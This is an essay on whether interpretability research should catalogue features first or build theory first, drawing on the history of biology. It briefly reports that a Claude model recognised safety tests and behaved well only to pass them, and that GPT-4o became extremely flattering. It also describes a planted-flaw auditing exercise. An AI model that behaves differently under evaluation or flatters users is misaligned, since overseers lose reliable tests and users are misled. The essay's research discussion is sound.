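| Could the theory plausibly have come without it? | Yes: Arora and colleagues reached a similar idea from word vectors | Probably not, since the heads were what needed explaining | Yes, and it did |

The feature lists came after the theory of superposition, so they can't have helped to produce it. Darwin, by contrast, inherited natural groups from naturalists who did not believe in common descent, which made the groups good evidence for it. Sparse autoencoders are designed to return sparse directions, so the sparsity of those directions is not independent evidence for superposition.

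The codon table is a closer match in its order of events, but its makers had already confirmed how cells read the code, and two different methods then agreed on what particular triplets meant. Feature lists have neither kind of support. The worst entries are more like Macleay's circles, because training pushes an autoencoder with 131,000 places to fill them all, much as his system required five groups in each circle. But half the entries in GPT-2's dictionaries recur almost every time a dictionary is trained, and no one could claim that consistency for Macleay's circles.

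Overall, the record most resembles anatomy between Vesalius and Harvey, when anatomists described real structures carefully but mostly with Galen's theory in mind. The tests of 2025 and 2026 resemble Vesalius's admission that he could not find Galen's pores. They show that many catalogue entries are missing, composite or accidental, but do not establish what the right units are. The comparison may be unfair to superposition, which could still turn out to be largely correct, unlike Galen's account of the blood.

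## What the cases imply for ordering interpretability research

Any advice that interpretability researchers take from these histories rests on a handful of episodes, so it is open to the doubts about case studies that Burian tried to answer. Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, warned that people who choose a case to fit their thesis may also distort the history, and that even two or three cases are too few to generalise from.

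In *The Problem with Case Studies*, Pitt argues that choosing the background to a case can beg the question too. He lists sixteen settings in which a historian could place Galileo, from the Counter-Reformation to his struggle to support his family. Concepts also change. Galileo observed Jupiter's moons through a telescope, while astronomers now count pictures assembled by computers from a space probe's signals as observations. The meaning of "description" has changed at least as much between Linnaeus, who counted stamens, and researchers who train sparse autoencoders, so a lesson from his work may not hold for theirs.

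It is easy to pick a history that fits. In a blog post comparing interpretability with medicine, tdooms, in *Neural networks and the human body*, blames the long life of the theory of the four bodily fluids on a failure to test it properly. The post goes on to recommend rigorous experiments and shared atlases of models. But Galen, who held that theory, was a skilled experimenter, so the history is less tidy than the moral. (The post does warn readers that its author knows nothing about medicine.)

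Burian concedes to Pitt that nobody can escape the risks of a biased sample and a hasty generalisation. He thinks historians can reduce them by following one problem over a long period, as in the history of the heart from Galen to Malpighi, or by comparing how different laboratories and disciplines tackled the same problem, as with the genetic code. Bolinska and Martin (2019), in *Negotiating History*, add that the biases Pitt describes also affect other ways of gaining knowledge. An interpretability researcher who chooses which neurons to show in a paper runs much the same risk of bias.

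Another remedy, which Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz recommend in *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, is to look for *hard cases* that challenge the thesis instead of illustrating it. Molecular biology is a hard case for people who want description first, classification before Darwin is one for people who want theory first, and each case weakened the position it challenged. Pitt's worry about generalising also matters less for negative conclusions, since one counterexample is enough to refute a rule about every science.

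Circulation, evolution, the double helix and the genetic code are all famous successes, and studying only successes creates a different bias that is harder to remove. Suppose 90 young sciences began by collecting and 9 succeeded, while 10 began by theorising and 5 succeeded. Most of the successes, 9 out of 14, would have begun by collecting, even though theorising had five times the success rate. Nobody has the real numbers, because historians seldom write about fields that failed.

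The most relevant missing case may be computational neuroscience. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Jang summarises an argument by the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey that interpretability took most of its concepts and methods from that field, including the idea that concepts are directions in a network's activation space and the practice of disabling parts to see what happens. In Sharkey's view, decades of such work had not brought enormous progress in understanding how brains compute. If he is right, computational neuroscience is a less encouraging precedent for interpretability than Darwin's work.

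### Histories that did not happen

The claim that Darwin needed the classifiers is a claim about what would have happened without them. Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, argues that all historical explanation works this way, since a cause matters only if things would have gone differently without it. Historians therefore use alternative histories either carefully or without noticing.

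Peter Bowler wrote a book about a world in which Darwin falls overboard in 1832. According to Dentinger's review, *Evolving Without Darwin* (2014), Bowler thinks evolution was already "in the air" but natural selection was not. Naturalists would still have accepted evolution, probably as a kind of progress resembling an embryo's development. Selection would have arrived only in the 1890s, through the biologist W. F. R. Weldon and the mathematician Karl Pearson, who studied variation within populations statistically. In an extract from the book, *What If Darwin Had Never Existed?* (2013), Bowler says this would have been too late for the theory to acquire the sinister reputation it has among its critics.

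In both Bowler's imagined history and the real one, evolution depended on different materials from natural selection. His imagined history also suggests that descriptive measurements of individuals, instead of lists of species, could have led to the theory of selection by another route. But Bowler doubts that Wallace would have launched the theory alone, because Wallace lacked the resources and the inclination and his ideas differed from Darwin's. If Bowler is right, Wallace is weaker evidence than he seems that the theory would have emerged without Darwin. *Darwinian we are not* objects that Bowler had to play down chance to keep his alternative plausible. His book is more useful for checking intuitions about what was inevitable than as evidence.

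Radick went further and tried out part of a history that didn't happen. Weldon had objected to Mendel sorting peas into yellow and green. In 1902 he published a colour plate of commercial peas that ran from green through greenish yellow to yellow, and argued that Mendel's categories hid variation that might explain how inheritance works. Weldon died in 1906 and Mendel's followers won. Radick and two colleagues at Leeds designed a course that began with genes interacting with their surroundings and introduced Mendel's patterns later, as special cases. Students who took it believed less strongly afterwards that genes determine traits, while the beliefs of students on an ordinary course did not change. The comparison was rough, because about thirty humanities students had nine lectures on the new course, while about thirty biology students had more than thirty lectures on the ordinary one.

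Scientists also compare possible paths when they plan. *Narratives of contingency and practices of comparing* (2024) describes German geneticists doing this between 1958 and 1968, when they were deciding how to take up molecular methods. Interpretability researchers who cite Hooke or Darwin are doing something similar, but they have the advantage of being able to try some of the alternatives.

### How networks differ from organisms

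Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. A single pass through a network is closed and deterministic, but a model is less so when it picks its words partly at random, holds long conversations and uses other software. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists these complications among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still looks far off.

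Interpretability researchers can record every weight and activation in a model, which weakens the argument for collecting data early. Darwin could not go back to the Galapagos to label his finches by island. Naturalists had to gather specimens before they knew which would matter, because they might never get another chance. An interpretability researcher who wants to test a new theory can usually run the model again and collect whatever data the theory requires.

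This works only if somebody has kept the model. Burian mentions that when he wrote, nobody could read the electronic data from the Mercury rockets because no remaining computer could translate them. He adds that no one knew the embryology of many sea creatures that biologists had studied well in the late nineteenth century. Saving training checkpoints may therefore be more useful than cataloguing them. A model with a billion weights takes up about two gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a two-terabyte disk would hold a thousand checkpoints.

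Interventions are also easy to run, so researchers can start with the methods of Harvey and Bernard without waiting for an atlas. But they face a problem that Harvey mostly avoided, which Google DeepMind calls self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so a part can look unimportant even if it normally produces most of the effect being studied.

Biologists have only one history of life to study, but interpretability researchers can retrain a network and see which structures recur and which were accidents, at least for small models. This makes comparison much more powerful than it was for naturalists, and it favours many short descriptions of different runs over one long description of a single model.

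The rules of learning are also known exactly, whereas Darwin had no correct account of inheritance. Simon and colleagues compare these rules to equations of motion, and say a theory is hard to develop because the system is complex, not because its workings are hidden. This is a reason to start theorising sooner than biologists could. But knowing the rules isn't enough to work out what they produce. Biologists who understood natural selection still could not deduce the codon table from it, and a network's features depend on its training data, whose structure nobody has described simply. Even if learning mechanics succeeds, researchers will still have to find out what a particular model has learned.

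New models arrive every few months, which counts against long catalogues. Linnaeus's species did not go out of date this way. Anthropic's list of more than 30 million features describes Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company has since replaced. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the list covered about 3 per cent of one model. A catalogue would keep its value if its entries carried over to later models, so researchers should test for that before extending it.

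Finally, interpretability researchers may have little time. The *Origin* appeared 124 years after the first edition of *Systema Naturae*. Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in AI systems within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. A short deadline counts against any plan that produces useful results only when it is complete, including a plan for a grand theory, which can take as long as a grand catalogue.

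### Full explanation or targeted use

The deadline partly explains a split over what interpretability is for. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team said it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It now starts from a practical problem and chooses a *proxy task*, a test on current models that would show real progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains the change with an example from Anthropic.

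Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer misbehaved in the company's safety tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years improving.

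Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) simplified the networks they studied by training language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task and studied what was left.

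A person can often understand one of these circuits completely in a day, according to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He concedes that neurons picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to understand than those in the circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet". Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most advanced models. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted the goal, arguing that AI systems take in more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind.

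Potts stands between the two sides. In August 2025 he still knew of no case in which interpretability had made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it without, as far as the public knows, examining the model's internals. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to a success, because behavioural tests had stopped working. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term. He also wants more deep theory.

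The historical cases don't clearly favor either side. Bacteriologists sorted pneumococci to make serums, and that work led to the discovery that genes are made of DNA. A practical purpose therefore doesn't prevent a fundamental discovery, though it doesn't make one likely either. The phage group had no practical purpose and made steady progress by simplifying, as Gao's team is trying to do. Both sides have moved away from long lists, so they disagree more about which questions to ask than about whether to describe first.

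### Cheap labels and cheap proofs

AI has greatly reduced the human labour needed for cataloguing. At one minute per entry, one person labelling 30 million features by hand would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Anthropic had an AI system label them instead. Google DeepMind reports that agents can now carry out some investigations from start to finish.

Writing a label now takes far less effort, but researchers still need experiments to find out whether an entry merits one. In 2026 tests by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, even largely random entries received good labels.

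Theory also takes less work now that AI models can prove research-level theorems. This should help most with precisely stated problems, but those in interpretability often aren't, partly because the field lacks a formal definition of a feature. Simon and colleagues also expect progress to look more like the growth of a science than of a branch of mathematics, with theorists testing their approximations against real networks.

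Crick's comma-free code shows that a theory can be mathematically sound and still be wrong about cells. If AI can produce theories as neat as that one in an afternoon, researchers will have far more of them to rule out. Making labels and proofs easier to produce increases the relative value of experiments that can tell a good entry or theory from a bad one.

### When to collect, simplify, intervene and stop

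Collecting widely is worthwhile when one specimen might mislead, as *E. coli* alone would probably have misled Chargaff. For networks, this means comparing several models, starting points and stages of training instead of cataloguing more of one model. A collection is also better evidence for a theory if the collectors didn't rely on that theory. The naturalists before Darwin collected without relying on his theory, but people who use sparse autoencoders to support superposition are using a method that already assumes it.

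Studying one simple system makes sense when the question is precise and the answer is probably the same everywhere, as it was for Luria and Delbrück. Interpretability researchers could agree on a few standard small models, a counterpart to the phage treaty. Delbrück's later work on *Phycomyces* shows that simplicity is not enough when nobody has done the groundwork. Researchers also have to check that a result from one system holds in others. Gao suggests linking a sparse model's internal states to those of an existing model, which might provide such a check.

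When two explanations fit the same description, researchers should intervene. Fabricius and Harvey agreed about what the valves in the veins look like, but it took Harvey's experiments on the arm to show what they do. Neither Jacob nor Monod could have done their decisive experiments alone. Monod had bacterial strains and chemicals that let him control exactly when the enzyme appeared, and Jacob could move genes from one bacterium to another. Burian concludes that people with opposing theories can settle a dispute if their tools let them be sure they are studying the same thing. Two teams with different dictionaries often can't be sure they are, so they should first agree on particular inputs and a particular edit to the network.

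Researchers should stop listing when the entries depend more on the collector's choices than on the object, as Macleay's circles did. A researcher can always get more features by training a larger dictionary. Researchers should also stop when new entries no longer change anyone's predictions. Theory determined how many entries the codon table needed, but there is no theory yet of how many features a network has.

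Google DeepMind's team aims to explore for two weeks, then look for a proxy task that could confirm what it has found, and it moves on if it can't find one. The team says it learned little about whether sparse autoencoders work from half a year of improving their accuracy and sparsity, and far more from trying them on tasks. A two-week limit would have ended the classification of plants before it became useful. The limit does much less harm in research on neural networks, because researchers can usually resume collecting observations whenever they have a reason to.

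### A worked example: the days of the week

Most dictionaries assume that each feature is a single direction. Jang describes an exception that researchers found in a language model, whose activations for the seven days of the week lie in a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. Superposition explains why features might crowd together at angles, but not why they should form a circle.

In the ideal case, and ignoring everything else in the activations, day number *k* lies at the point

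(cos(360° × *k*/7), sin(360° × *k*/7))

so neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Going forward three days then means turning by three-sevenths of a circle, whichever day one starts from. With seven unrelated directions, a model would have to learn 49 separate facts, one for each combination of a starting day and a number of days from 0 to 6.

A sparse autoencoder could describe the circle perfectly with seven entries called "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, each active by itself. The labels would be excellent, but nobody could tell from the list that the days form a circle. Someone could still recover the circle by measuring the angles between entries, but only if they thought to do so. The problem is worse with twelve months, because neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart. That gives a cosine of 0.87, so they would count as matching directions under the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo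 and Belrose used.

Each order of work suggests a different plan:

| Order | First steps | Later steps | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description first | Build dictionaries of several sizes for several models, group entries that respond to related words, and plot each group | Look for shapes that recur and ask what could explain them | Shapes with too many dimensions to plot, and whether the model uses any of them |
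| Theory first | Work out which arrangement would make a calculation easy, and predict circles for things that repeat | Look for the predicted circles and test them | Shapes that no theorist has a reason to expect |
| No fixed order | Train a small network on calendar sums, look inside, guess the mechanism and edit it | Take the best guess to a large language model and test it there | Anything that calendar sums do not require |

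The worry in the last column of the second row has a real example. The years of the twentieth century also form a circular arrangement, although they do not repeat. Only the wide survey was likely to find this, because a theorist who derived circles from calendar arithmetic would not have predicted it, and someone who trained a small network on calendar sums would have had no reason to look for it.

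The survey alone can't show what the circles are for. Days might form a circle because the model calculates with them, or merely because neighbouring days turn up in similar sentences. Sharkey favours the first kind of explanation, in which the days form a circle because some mechanism has to count round the week. His method, *parameter decomposition*, splits a network's weights into parts that each carry out one mechanism, so that removing a part makes no difference on inputs where its mechanism isn't needed. In June 2025 he did not yet have a version that worked on large models.

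A simple experiment could distinguish a circle from seven separate directions. Researchers would average the activations for Monday and Wednesday and put the result back into the model. If the seven directions are unrelated, the average represents a weak "Monday" together with a weak "Wednesday", but on a circle it points exactly towards Tuesday. If the model then behaved as if the day were Tuesday, it would be treating the days as positions on a curve. The result would need careful interpretation, because the average might be a state that never occurs in normal use, which is the problem Saphra raised about edits.

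A short survey followed quickly by the experiment looks best for this question. The survey takes little work and found the years, while the experiment tests something that labelled entries could not settle, however many there were. A researcher who wanted to know how a model does arithmetic might reasonably start with theory, because the possible methods are easier to list in advance.

### What would favour one order over another

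Interpretability researchers could test the order of work by experiment, which historians can't do for nineteenth-century biology. Organisers could train small models whose mechanisms only the organisers know, then randomly assign teams to catalogue first, theorise first or work as they please, all with the same time and computing power. They would score each team on how well it predicted the effects of edits to the model that it had not tried. Radick's classroom study shows why the groups should be alike and have the same hours.

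Amodei describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others had to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise did not compare different orders of work, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. A fair test would compare those orders and include flaws that nobody planted.

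The results would favour description first if the cataloguing teams found mechanisms that nobody else had thought of and their entries recurred across different methods. The case for theory first would be stronger if theorists correctly predicted structures in ordinary models that the catalogues had missed. The belief-state results come closest to this so far, though most of them use artificial data. If the free teams did best by switching often, or if the order made little difference, researchers could stop debating which should come first and choose their methods for each problem.
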